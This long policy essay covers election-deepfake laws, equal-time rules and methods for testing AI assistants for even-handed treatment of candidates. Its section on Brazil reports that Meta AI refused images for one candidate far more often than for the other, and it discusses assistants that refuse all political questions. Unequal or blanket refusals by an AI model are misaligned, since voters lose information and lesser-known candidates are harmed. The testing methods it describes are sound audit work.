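By June 2026, 31 American states had laws on election deepfakes, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in the Kansas Press Association article. Of these, 28 require disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even with a label. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counts 31 but puts Oregon among the outright bans. Most of the laws with a time limit apply only in the 90 days before an election. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to identify the AI tool and record when someone used it. Louisiana's 2026 law allows up to two years in prison for the worst violations but does not cover deepfakes of candidates for federal office.

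Federal judges have ruled against political deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies and had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice, brought the California case. He challenged a 2024 state law that banned realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate and exempted satire only if it carried a label. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Mendez agreed that political deepfakes are a real danger and that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, but he ruled against the law because of how the legislature had written it.

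Hawaii lost in January 2026 to the Babylon Bee, a satirical website that was also a plaintiff in California. The Montana case concerned mailers from Accountability in State Government, a political committee. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a page by the committee's lawyers, the mailers used AI images to criticize legislators' voting records, and one showed a candidate who had supported a gas tax bill pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. Other mailers added pride flags to pictures of candidates. After three candidates complained, the state's election commissioner opened an investigation. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that he later said he would dismiss the complaints, but the court found that the committee could still sue. On September 16, 2026,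 Judge Susan Watters issued a preliminary injunction against enforcing the law.

Minnesota's law is stricter than the others but is still in force. It makes spreading certain deepfakes a crime in the 90 days before an election, even if they are labeled. It covers people who reasonably should have known that the item was fake, as well as those who did know, according to the text published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law because the legislator who asked had waited 16 months, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Kohls had also sued in Minnesota, but the court held that he lacked standing because he had not shown that the law threatened him, according to Moreno (2026), in *8th Circ. Lets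 Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*.

Elon Musk's company X ran into the same problem, as Weld (2025) reports in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*. The state has since asked the court to dismiss X's amended complaint, again for lack of standing, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. None of these rulings decided whether the law violates the First Amendment, so Minnesota's success in court is a poor reason to copy the law's wording.

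X did better against a second California law, which required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. Judge Mendez struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with a federal law, Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Section 230 protects online services from liability for what their users post. An AI provider could probably not rely on it in the same way, since users don't write the assistant's answers.

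### The drafting choices that sank the laws

California's law covered fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that could help one. A campaign could not have used a fake of its opponent taking a bribe, but it could have used one of its own candidate pulling a child from a burning house if it added a disclaimer. Mendez called this kind of distinction the "essence of viewpoint discrimination". Watters found that Montana's law also restricted speech by viewpoint. It applies to AI content that depicts a candidate or party in order to damage their reputation or otherwise mislead voters, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). In Brazil, the TSE's ban on campaign deepfakes avoids this problem because it applies whether they harm a candidate or favor one.

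California and Hawaii also made people predict the effect of a message before they could know whether it was legal. California's test was whether content was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects. Mendez gave the example of a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might anger some voters and delight others. The state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody that prompted the case. Hawaii punished "reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes. Shanlyn Park, the judge in the Hawaii case, thought officials could enforce such a vague standard selectively against views they disliked, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Drafters have a better chance with a test of what the content shows, such as whether a reasonable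 viewer would take it for a real recording of the candidate.

The labels were another problem. In California, the required lettering would often have filled the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Hawaii required the label to stay up for the whole video in letters at least as large as any other text, and it also required a citation to the original footage. Montana's size requirement was modest, at 4% of the picture height, the figure federal law uses for sponsors' names, but its wording was harsher. Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) requires the advertiser to state that the content "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Few campaigns would run an advertisement labeled as false, and nobody would mistake an image of a gas pump full of banknotes for a real photograph.

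Exempting satire does not guarantee that a law will survive a challenge. Montana exempted satire and parody completely, without requiring a label, and still lost. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, is therefore too simple in attributing the defeats in California and Hawaii to a failure to exempt satire.

Mendez also objected that California let any recipient of a fake sue, which invited political opponents to harass each other with lawsuits. He further objected that broadcasters, websites and candidates who posted fakes of themselves had easier rules than ordinary citizens. Park found nothing in the legislative record to show that Hawaii's lawmakers had considered alternatives such as public education or enforcing the existing law against election fraud, and said the state could not excuse this by saying that education would cost more.

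Some narrower laws should survive. Mendez suggested covering only false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or only speech that actually interferes with voters. A state could also limit the right to sue to candidates whom a fake has harmed. Requiring a neutral label on every realistic fake of a candidate, flattering or not, would remove the viewpoint discrimination, but the requirement might still fail. Mendez held that compelled labels on political speech face strict scrutiny, and refused to apply the lighter test that courts use for campaign finance disclosure. If other judges agree, laws requiring "paid for by" labels will remain much easier to defend in the United States than laws requiring "made with AI" labels.

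The victories were narrow. Mendez's order protects only the people who sued from enforcement of the California law, and Watters limited the Montana injunction in the same way. The Montana order left the committee free to run its planned advertisements in the general election, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (2026). Other Montana campaigns still had to label theirs or risk a penalty, which for a second violation can include six months in jail under Montana Code Annotated's *Penalties* (2025).

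### A political file for the campaign chatbot

In the invented district, voters would learn from a label that software was texting them, and from an imprint who had paid for it. Neither would help the rival candidate find out what the campaign chatbot had said in its 40,000 conversations. For that, the law would have to require the campaign and its vendor to post online something like the station's political file.

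| Entry | What the campaign publishes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Who pays and who controls the payer, the vendor's name, and the cost so far | Before the first text, then weekly |
| Model | The model and version, and any further training to make it more persuasive | Before the first text and after any change |
| Instructions | The standing instructions and fact sheets that the model works from | Within one business day of any change |
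| Reach | Numbers of people texted, people who replied and conversations, by area | Weekly |
| Sample | The chatbot's side of 100 conversations chosen at random, with personal details removed | Weekly |

The instructions are the most informative entry because they would show whether the campaign had told the chatbot to avoid mentioning the vote, attack the rival's record or make as many factual claims as possible. The one-day deadline is the same as for a station's political file.

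The campaign would object that publishing the instructions exposes its strategy. Broadcast advertisers have to disclose what they say and how much they pay, but not their internal reasoning. American courts might be sympathetic to the objection, since in 2003 a federal appeals court stopped the FEC from routinely publishing internal strategy documents it had collected from a labor federation and the Democratic Party. A workable compromise would be to publish what the chatbot is allowed to tell voters but not why the campaign chose particular voters. If a court rejected even that, the sample would still show the results of the instructions.

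Over four weeks the sample would contain 400 conversations, or 1% of the total. At the average error rate in the *Science* experiments, it would include about 360 inaccurate statements, giving rivals and journalists plenty of material. If the chatbot made a particular accusation in 400 of its 40,000 conversations, the sample would have about a 2% chance of missing it entirely. If it made the accusation in only 40, that chance would rise to 67%. The sample would therefore probably reveal a campaign's main arguments but could easily miss a lie told to a small group. Because a campaign would pick its polite conversations, the election authority should choose the sample.

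Publishing every conversation would expose far too much private information, even though it would catch the rare lies. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and immigration status. A full archive would also give the rival campaign, and anyone else, a political profile of up to 40,000 voters. Removing names is not enough, because neighbors could recognize a nurse who mentions her hospital and her three sons. Publishing only the chatbot's side helps, but its replies often repeat what the voter has said, so a person would still have to check each one. At five minutes per conversation, checking 400 would take about 33 hours, which even a modest campaign could manage. The vendor should keep the full transcripts under seal until the period for election challenges ends, so that a court can order a search for a specific claim.

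A public test number would protect privacy even better, because anyone could text it and reach the same chatbot, running on the same instructions, without exposing any voter's conversation. A campaign might program the test version to respond more carefully than the one voters reach, but the authority could compare its responses with the random sample.

Outside auditors can already test a general-purpose assistant in this way, but they cannot see the provider's instructions for political questions or how many people ask such questions. A provider could publish its instructions and the monthly number of people asking each type of question without releasing the conversations of the district's 60,000 voters.

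## Equal time and equal treatment of candidates

If an AI provider published its political instructions and usage figures, candidates could see how its assistant treated them, but they could not compel better treatment. American broadcast law gives candidates a remedy, the right to equal time. In 2026 the FCC reopened an old argument about that right, and Brazil's electoral court tried to enforce a similar right against Meta's AI assistant.

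### How an American candidate claims equal time

Almost any appearance by a rival on a station, including a cameo or a comedy bit, can allow a candidate to claim equal time, according to the law firm Covington. The station does not have to notify the other candidates, so they have to watch its political file and make their claim within seven days, according to *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Only candidates for the same office can claim equal time, and before a primary, only those seeking the same party's nomination can.

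The station must then offer "comparable time and placement", meaning a slot of similar length with a similar audience, though not necessarily on the same program. Rivals pay only if the first candidate paid. Just before the 2024 election, Kamala Harris appeared in a short skit on *Saturday Night Live*. Donald Trump's campaign asked for equal time, and NBC stations ran two one-minute Trump commercials for free the next day, as Columbus (2026) recounts in *Brendan Carr Has a Point About the Equal Time Rule*.

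News programs are exempt from the equal time rule because it once threatened to keep candidates off the news. In 1959, Lar Daly, a fringe candidate for mayor of Chicago, demanded time because news reports had shown his opponents, and the FCC agreed with him. The president of NBC warned of "a major curtailment" of campaign coverage, and Congress passed the exemptions that year. The exemptions did not at first cover debates, so Congress had to suspend the rule for the Kennedy–Nixon debates of 1960. Presidential nominees did not debate on television again until 1976, a year after the FCC reinterpreted the exemptions to include debates. Some nominees in the intervening years had their own reasons to avoid a debate, but any station that staged one would also have owed time to every minor candidate on the ballot.

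A station could still escape equal time by keeping every candidate off the air. In 1971 Congress stopped stations from doing this to federal candidates with a rule called reasonable access, which requires commercial stations to give or sell them reasonable amounts of time. In 1979 the television networks refused to sell President Jimmy Carter's reelection campaign a half-hour that December, which they considered too early. The Supreme Court sided with the campaign. Candidates for state and local office have no such right, so a station may turn all of them away.

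Two other rules protect candidates who get on the air. In the last weeks before a vote, a station must charge them no more per spot than its best commercial customer pays. If a car dealer gets a discount for buying 500 spots, a candidate who buys one pays the same price per spot. Outside groups don't get this discount. The station also may not censor what a candidate says, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that nobody can sue it over a candidate's defamatory statements, because it has no control over them. An AI provider probably could not expect that immunity for its assistant's own descriptions of a candidate.

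Reasonable access is the requirement drafters are most likely to forget. Without a similar requirement, a provider could satisfy an equal treatment rule by having its assistant refuse to discuss any candidate.

### The fairness doctrine

People often confuse equal time with the fairness doctrine, an FCC policy that lasted from 1949 to 1987. The doctrine dealt mainly with issues, requiring stations to cover controversial public questions and include opposing views. It did not require equal minutes for each side, and the station chose the speakers. The right of reply that the Supreme Court upheld in *Red Lion* grew out of the doctrine. Congress had put equal time in a statute, so that rule remained in force after the FCC dropped the doctrine.

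The FCC had concluded that stations avoided controversy so they would not owe anyone a reply. *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1997) found that the share of AM radio stations with news and talk formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. This supports the FCC's view, although AM stations were also losing their music audience to FM and needed something else to broadcast.

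A fairness doctrine for AI would be much harder to administer than the broadcast version. A station covered a few controversies a week, but an assistant may answer questions about thousands in a day, and a regulator would have to decide which views on each one should be mentioned. A rule requiring equal treatment of candidates would be easier to administer because it would apply to a short list of named people.

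### Free airtime in Britain and Brazil

Some countries give candidates airtime instead of waiting for one of them to complain. In Britain, broadcasters allocate party election broadcasts under criteria from Ofcom and the BBC. A party normally qualifies for one in a general election if it contests at least a sixth of the seats in England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, and parties with more past and current support get more broadcasts. The parties make the films, which last less than five minutes, and the broadcasters show them for free.

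Brazil's stations carry free election programs and short spots for several weeks before the vote. A 2015 law allocates 90% of the airtime according to how many seats the parties behind each candidate hold in the lower house of Congress, and divides the other 10% equally among all qualifying candidates. In a runoff, the two candidates get equal time.

That switch creates a natural experiment. In *Campaign Advertising and Election Outcomes*, da Silveira and de Mello (2011) compared the change in each finalist's share of airtime between rounds of Brazilian governors' races with the change in their share of the vote. A candidate's record and personality stay the same in those few weeks, so they cannot explain the change in votes. Each additional percentage point of airtime raised a candidate's vote share by about a quarter of a percentage point.

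At that rate, a candidate who went from 40% of the airtime to 50% would gain about 2.5 points, or 12,500 votes in the invented district of 500,000 voters. That is more than four times the highest estimate for the campaign chatbot. The figure may be too high for today, because Brazilians had fewer alternatives to broadcast television at the time of these races, and because supporters of eliminated candidates had to choose someone new in the runoff. But it suggests that the formula for sharing time can matter more than the content of any one message, and that a formula based on seats gives established parties a substantial advantage.

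Free airtime would be easier to adapt to assistants than equal time. A legislature could require assistants to show each candidate's own short statement when a voter asks about the race, and nobody would have to judge whether the assistant's answer was fair. In the United States, this requirement would raise a First Amendment problem under *Tornillo*, so showing the statements would probably have to be voluntary.

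### The FCC and the talk shows

American talk shows had long relied on the exemption for news interviews. The FCC exempted programs such as *Jerry Springer* and Howard Stern's radio show, then in 2006 rejected a complaint about Arnold Schwarzenegger's appearance on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* a month before an election for governor. Stations do not need permission to use the exemption, so most assumed that it covered their own interviews too.

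On January 21, 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau issued a public notice telling television stations not to assume that their talk shows were exempt from the equal time rule. It said that earlier decisions granting exemptions applied only to the programs they named, and that the FCC had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify. A program "motivated by partisan purposes" would not qualify. The bureau encouraged stations to ask for a formal ruling. Covington points out that a public notice cannot overturn earlier decisions or change the rule, but stations had reason to take it seriously because their licenses depend on the FCC.

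James Talarico, then seeking the Democratic nomination for senator in Texas, appeared on ABC's *The View* on February 2. Days later, Fox News cited an anonymous FCC source saying the agency would investigate the program. On February 16, Stephen Colbert told viewers of *The Late Show* that CBS had forbidden him to broadcast an interview with Talarico. CBS disputed this, saying it had warned the show that the interview could entitle rival candidates to equal time and had offered ways to provide it, but the show chose to put the interview online instead. The interview drew millions of views online, and Talarico later won the nomination.

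The FCC has a reasonable legal case. The exemption protects news judgment, and Columbus notes that Congress's 1959 discussions show it did not want stations to choose guests for a candidate's political advantage. He counted 30 appearances by current or former candidates on Colbert's show in 2025 and 2026. Democrats made 29 of them, and the other was by Adam Kinzinger, a Republican who had endorsed Harris. On *The View* the count was 31 to 4. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said he was only reminding networks of a duty Congress had given them, and the notice did not forbid any interview. Texas had not yet held its primary, so the rule would have let Talarico's Democratic rivals, including Jasmine Crockett, claim time from CBS, but not any Republican.

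The guest counts are less conclusive than they look, since they include people who were not running for office at the time, and some Republicans may have declined invitations. The bigger problem is that the notice left out radio, where conservative hosts dominate. Ken Paxton, a Republican in the same Senate race, had appeared on Sean Hannity's radio show in December. Carr said the FCC left out radio because it had not seen anyone misreading a relevant radio precedent. Yet Stern's exemption was a radio precedent, and stations could misread it in the same way. Wiley's lawyers thought the guidance would logically apply to radio as well.

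FIRE called the policy "naked partisanship" and argued that a Democratic administration would be just as wrong to demand equal time from conservative radio hosts. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, described it as part of a campaign to control speech and urged stations not to soften their coverage out of fear. The notice did not define a test for partisan purpose, so a producer could not know how many Republican guests would be enough.

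The Colbert interview is good evidence that the rule can keep political speech off the air, because by either account of what happened, the interview did not air on television. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens. CBS's motives also complicate the case, because its owner, Paramount, was trying to buy Warner Bros. Discovery and needed regulators' approval. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia still appeared on Colbert's show after the notice while running for reelection, but equal time did not apply because neither had yet qualified for the ballot.

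A similar rule for AI should not depend on motive. If an assistant's answers were exempt unless they had a partisan purpose, an official appointed by one of the candidates could decide which companies to investigate. A test that counts refusals would leave that official much less discretion. The rule should also cover every large assistant from the start, because an agency that can choose its targets will face the same accusation as Carr, deserved or not.

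### Brazil's case against Meta

The Brazilian dispute began over an image that Meta AI would make for one candidate in the 2026 presidential runoff but not the other, a difference newspapers were reporting on October 14, eleven days before the vote. Brazilians vote by typing a candidate's number into a machine, so a picture of a name and number is a basic campaign poster. President Lula had 13 and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro had 22. Brasilino (2026) reports in *Kassio se reúne com Meta para apurar suposto favorecimento da IA* that journalists at Metrópoles asked the assistant inside WhatsApp for an image with the words "Lula 13" and it refused, then seconds later produced one for "Flávio 22". The technology site Olhar Digital got a similar result, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Meta AI apresenta resultados diferentes em pedidos com Lula e Flávio*.

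Meta replied that it had temporarily barred the tool from recommending candidates or generating images of them, to comply with Brazil's election rules, and that it had now also blocked requests that used only a first name and ballot number. Under that policy, the tool should have refused both posters. Meta did not tell Metrópoles why the tool had produced one of them. A likely explanation is that a filter for candidates' names would catch "Lula", which is distinctive, more easily than "Flávio", which is common. If so, Meta treated the candidates very differently even though its policy was the same for both.

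The correction was uneven at first. Guimarães (2026) reports in *Após se recusar a fazer imagem de 'Lula 13', IA da Meta* that Olhar Digital found Meta AI now refused to generate Bolsonaro's image as well, but that another newspaper's test found it did so only for some users.

Lula's coalition took Meta to the TSE over much more than the assistant. It alleged that Facebook and Instagram had restricted the reach of posts by the coalition and its allies, and that Meta had wrongly limited the coalition's advertising account. The judge in charge of the case, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, issued 17 orders for corrections, with a fine of R$500,000 for each day of noncompliance. The full court confirmed the orders, which were all in force until the end of the runoff. The court's ruling, TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), explains what happened to them.

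| What the court ordered Meta to do | What the court found |
|---|---|
| Stop reducing the reach of political posts about either candidate, except where the law allows it | Partly met; Meta gave only general assurances of equality |
| Exclude only candidates' official profiles, and those profiles' unpaid posts, from recommendations | Met |
| Have a person review restrictions on the campaigns' advertising accounts | Partly met |
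| Suspend election advertisements from buyers with no right to run them, and accept no more (two orders) | Meta suspended them after the deadline |
| Block new synthetic content in the final period and end paid promotion on time | Meta did not prove that it had switched promotion off |
| Finish investigating 255 allegedly fake profiles | Met after the deadline |
| Check the AI labels on 1,204 posts | Met |
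| Apply identical criteria to both candidates in Meta AI | Partly met |
| Handle complaints from both sides equally | Meta's report covered only some channels and dates |
| Lift mistaken restrictions on the Lula campaign's advertising account | Met |
| Deliver promotion that the campaign had paid for and not received | Met |
| Repair the system that labels synthetic content | Meta did not prove that it had |
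| Supply reports and technical information (the remaining orders) | Late or incomplete; Meta never filed a report due within 48 hours |

Meta reported in its own filing that, before the correction, Meta AI had refused 98.1% of requests for images supporting Lula and 24.7% of those supporting Bolsonaro (Macia, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens*). Bellizze accepted that Meta had reduced the difference but found no proof that it now treated the candidates identically.

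Meta told the court on October 19 that it treated content about both candidates equally, and it attached a technical document describing how (Pontes, 2026, *Ao TSE, Meta nega tratamento desigual entre candidaturas presidenciais*). It later argued that outside studies of its platforms had not accounted for differences between the campaigns' online strategies or for people watching the same video repeatedly. At the hearing, its lawyers called the accusations "false and unfounded" (Richter, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*). Meta admitted that it had switched off some of Lula's advertisements by mistake because of technical problems. A lawyer for Lula's coalition replied that the company could not explain why its errors had all hurt the same side.

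On November 10, after Lula had won the runoff, the seven judges unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million (about €1.2 million) for complying late and incompletely, and for answering in English, in aggregate figures or in generalities. They charged R$500,000 a day for October 17 to 19 and R$1 million a day for October 20 to 25 (Lourenço, 2026, *TSE condena Meta a pagar multa de R$ 7,5 milhões*). They refused the coalition's request for R$10 million.

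The judges did not find that Meta had tried to help Bolsonaro. Such a finding would have required strong proof of intent, and the coalition had used a fast procedure that does not allow expert evidence. Il Post's *Meta è stata multata in Brasile per non aver rispettato alcune norme* (2026) says the court found nothing to show that Meta had favored a candidate. This is accurate but easy to mistake for an acquittal. Richter reports that the TSE is still investigating the question. On the day of the fine, the federal police also opened an inquiry into foreign interference, including possible manipulation of platforms' algorithms.

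An American candidate can look up a rival's airtime in a public file. Lula's lawyers could read some of Meta's documents at the court's office but could not copy them, and the judges kept the technical papers on Meta's algorithms secret. So the coalition that brought the case could not check Meta's main evidence of equal treatment. Anyone with WhatsApp could, however, repeat the journalists' test of the assistant.

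Like CBS, Meta found that the easiest way to treat candidates equally was to give none of them anything. Voters lose little when an AI system refuses to draw campaign posters. If it also refused to answer questions about where candidates stand on taxes or health care, voters would lose useful information, and the less famous candidates would probably be hurt the most.

### Testing an assistant with paired prompts

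The standard test for equal treatment is a more careful version of the journalists' method, with more prompts. A tester writes a request that a voter might make, then copies it and changes only the candidate's name, party and number. Each request goes into a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones. Testers should also use several accounts, since Meta's correction reached some users before others, and repeat the test whenever the model may have changed. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), a Brazilian study that asked assistants whom to vote for, ran in March, before the TSE's ban on voting advice took effect. ITS Rio ran a second round in May, about two months after the ban took effect.

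Refusals are the easiest result to count, while tone takes more work to measure. Testers can replace the names in the answers with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and have people from different parties rate how favorable each answer is without knowing whom it describes. They can also compare the answers' length and number of factual errors.

To test order of mention, the tester asks about all the candidates at once, varies their order in the question and counts how often each comes first in the answer. The assistants that almost always named Lula before Bolsonaro would fail a strict version of this test. It is unclear how much the order matters to voters. The closest evidence concerns ballots. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, Ho and Imai (2008) found that being listed first on California's ballots raised major-party candidates' vote share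 by one to three percentage points in primaries but had no detectable effect on it in general elections. A drafter could reasonably require random order in answers about a primary or an obscure local race but not in answers about a presidential runoff.

The number of prompts depends on the size of the gap that the tester wants to detect. If the assistant refuses a share *p*₁ of requests about one candidate and *p*₂ about the other, the number needed for each candidate is roughly

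*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 comes from the conventional choice of an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a gap where there is none. For refusal rates of 47.5% and 52.5%, the formula gives about 1,570 prompts per candidate. For Meta AI's rates it gives three, but the formula is unreliable for such small numbers, and 20 is a safer minimum. With 20 prompts per candidate, the tester would expect about five refusals for Bolsonaro and 20 for Lula. If the assistant treated them alike, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million tests.

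| Gap in refusal rates | Prompts needed per candidate |
|---|---|
| 73 points, as with Meta AI | About 20 |
| 20 points, near 50% | About 95 |
| 10 points, near 50% | About 390 |
| 5 points, near 50% | About 1,570 |

A single voter could therefore have detected Meta AI's unequal treatment of candidates in an afternoon. Detecting a five-point gap takes more than 3,000 answers, which an election authority could still collect cheaply with automated tools. The prompts have to differ in substance, because asking the same question 1,570 times shows only how the assistant handles that question. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate will wrongly flag a fair assistant two or three times a year, so a regulator should repeat a test before acting on the result.

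A law should also specify how large a gap in refusal rates has to be before it matters. If half of the 60,000 voters who consult the assistant in the hypothetical district ask about one candidate and half ask about the other, a five-point gap would mean 1,500 more refusals for one side. With Meta AI's rates, the difference would be about 22,000.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of political even-handedness, though the tests focused more on arguments about policies than on treatment of rival candidates. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A typical pair asked the model to argue for the Democratic approach to an issue and then for the Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether the model helped both sides equally well, acknowledged opposing views, or refused. On the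 first measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader checked the answers for five faults, including stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, and inflaming it. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias and emotionally charged ones produced more, with charged liberal questions having a larger effect than charged conservative ones. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs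 of political bias.

In both tests, the company chose the questions and used its own model to grade the answers. Anthropic published its prompts and method, so others can repeat the test with a different grader, which makes its results more useful to a regulator. Both tests cover models that the companies have since replaced. Neither would have detected Meta AI's problem, because neither included requests for campaign posters of named Brazilian politicians. A general score for even-handedness cannot replace tests about the real candidates in the weeks before a vote.

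### What counts as neutral

Voters may not agree with a company's grader. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge models' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought most models leaned left, and prompting the models to be neutral reduced this impression. Letting people from several parties define neutrality is appealing in an election, but an accurate answer can seem biased to people who believe something false.

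*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher et al., 2025) argues that every choice of facts and framing has some political effect, so developers should aim for a workable approximation of neutrality. This seems right for tone and emphasis, but it does not justify a 73-point gap in refusals.

Equal treatment is harder to put into practice when there are many candidates. Its meaning is clear in a runoff between two, but with 12, a 300-word answer that treats them all equally gives each one 25 words, too few to explain a tax plan. American equal time law would still require equality, which is one reason stations wanted exemptions for news. The British and Brazilian formulas give more time to parties with more support, which helps those that are already large. An assistant could list every candidate in random order with a link to each one's own statement, then answer in equal detail about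 any candidate the voter asks for. More candidates also make testing harder, because 12 candidates form 66 pairs, and testing each pair with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about three even if the assistant were perfectly fair.

Equal treatment is even harder when the facts favor one candidate. If one candidate has a fraud conviction and the other doesn't, an assistant that describes both in equally warm terms misleads voters. British broadcasters must show "due impartiality", which means impartiality appropriate to the subject, so they don't have to give every view equal time or respect. That standard works for a broadcaster with experienced editors and a regulator that judges individual complaints, but it would be a vague instruction for a company whose software writes 60,000 answers in a single district.

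A tester can avoid part of the problem by inventing the candidates. If the tester gives the assistant two fictional politicians who have the same fraud conviction and the same tax plan and differ only in party, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the party label. For real candidates, the tester can prepare a list of established facts about each and count how many the assistant gets wrong or leaves out. A candidate with a worse record will still get a worse description, but the assistant should be equally accurate about both.

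## Bans on paid advertising, on targeting and on voting advice

A ban seems simpler than a requirement that AI assistants treat candidates equally, because judging equal treatment takes thousands of test prompts and some disputed decisions about what equal means. Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio, the EU restricts the use of personal data to choose who sees a political message, and since March 2026 Brazil has forbidden AI companies to advise people how to vote. But bans are hard to defend in court. Governments lost three of the four leading cases on bans like Britain's and won the other by a single vote.

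### Britain's ban on broadcast advertising

British law makes broadcasters responsible for complying with the ban on political advertising. Ofcom can fine a station that carries a political advertisement, so a clearance body checks scripts in advance, and most political advertisements are never filmed.

The ban covers only paid airtime. An advocacy group can still argue its case on news and discussion programs, in newspapers, on billboards and online, and the parties still get their free broadcasts.

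Parliament renewed the ban in 2003 without a vote against it, knowing that it might violate the European Convention on Human Rights. The minister in charge said she could not declare the bill compatible with the Convention, because the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against a similar Swiss ban two years earlier. The Electoral Commission and Parliament's human rights committee considered narrower versions but found none that seemed workable.

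### From VgT to Animal Defenders

The Swiss case was *VgT Verein gegen Tierfabriken v. Switzerland* (2001). VgT, a group opposed to factory farming, made a commercial responding to the meat industry's advertising. It showed pigs in cramped pens and urged viewers to eat less meat. The Swiss broadcaster refused to air it because it was political, although the industry's commercials were on the air. The European Court ruled unanimously for VgT. The judges doubted that the ban met a pressing need, because the group could have published the same message in a newspaper. They also saw no sign that VgT was a powerful financial group that threatened the broadcaster's independence.

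Norway lost in *TV Vest and Rogaland Pensjonistparti v. Norway* (2008), in a ruling that was again unanimous. The media regulator had fined a local station for selling short advertisements to the Pensioners Party before the 2003 local elections. Norway argued that its ban protected small parties from rich ones. But the Pensioners Party was small, and news programs hardly mentioned it, so paid advertising was its only way to reach voters through television.

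In both cases the judges asked whether the speaker was the kind the ban was meant to stop. On that approach Britain should have lost too, because Animal Defenders International was no richer or more dangerous than VgT. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), however, the majority asked whether the ban was justified as a whole, and if it was, its effect on one harmless group mattered much less.

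The majority gave Britain credit for how thoroughly Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban. It accepted that exemptions for harmless groups would be hard to run, since a rich sponsor could set up several small groups and regulators would have to decide which were genuine. Animal Defenders also had plenty of other outlets, including the internet. The majority thought broadcasting still had an influence that the internet lacked. People choose what they look at online, so information there "does not have the same synchronicity or impact as broadcasted information".

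Eight of the 17 judges dissented. They could not see how nearly the same ban could violate free speech in Switzerland but not in Britain, and they thought that a careful debate in Parliament did not make a ban any less restrictive. Their first objection is reasonable. A government that copies the British ban should expect a close case, and one that skips the studies and debates will probably lose.

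### Why Australia's ban failed

In 1991 Australia's Parliament banned political advertising on radio and television during election campaigns and made stations give free airtime instead. Parties already in Parliament got 90% of it, in proportion to their votes at the previous election, while unions, charities and business groups got none.

The High Court struck the law down in *Australian Capital Television v Commonwealth* (1992). Chief Justice Anthony Mason accepted that Parliament could try to make parties less dependent on donors, but he objected that the law favored the parties already in power and shut almost everybody else out of the most influential medium. The European Court of Human Rights treated television's influence as a reason to allow a ban, whereas the High Court

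 treated it as a reason against one, because speakers lose more when they are excluded from a powerful medium.

British advocacy groups have no free airtime either, so differences in the facts do not fully explain why the two courts disagreed. The European majority trusted a legislature that had studied the problem, whereas the Australian judges noticed that the legislators had written a rule that would help them keep their seats.

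### Does AI conversation have television's power?

A legislature that banned campaign chatbots could make the ban general by applying it to every party and advocacy group, and campaigns would still have many other ways to reach voters. The legislature would find it much harder to show that AI conversation has a special power over voters.

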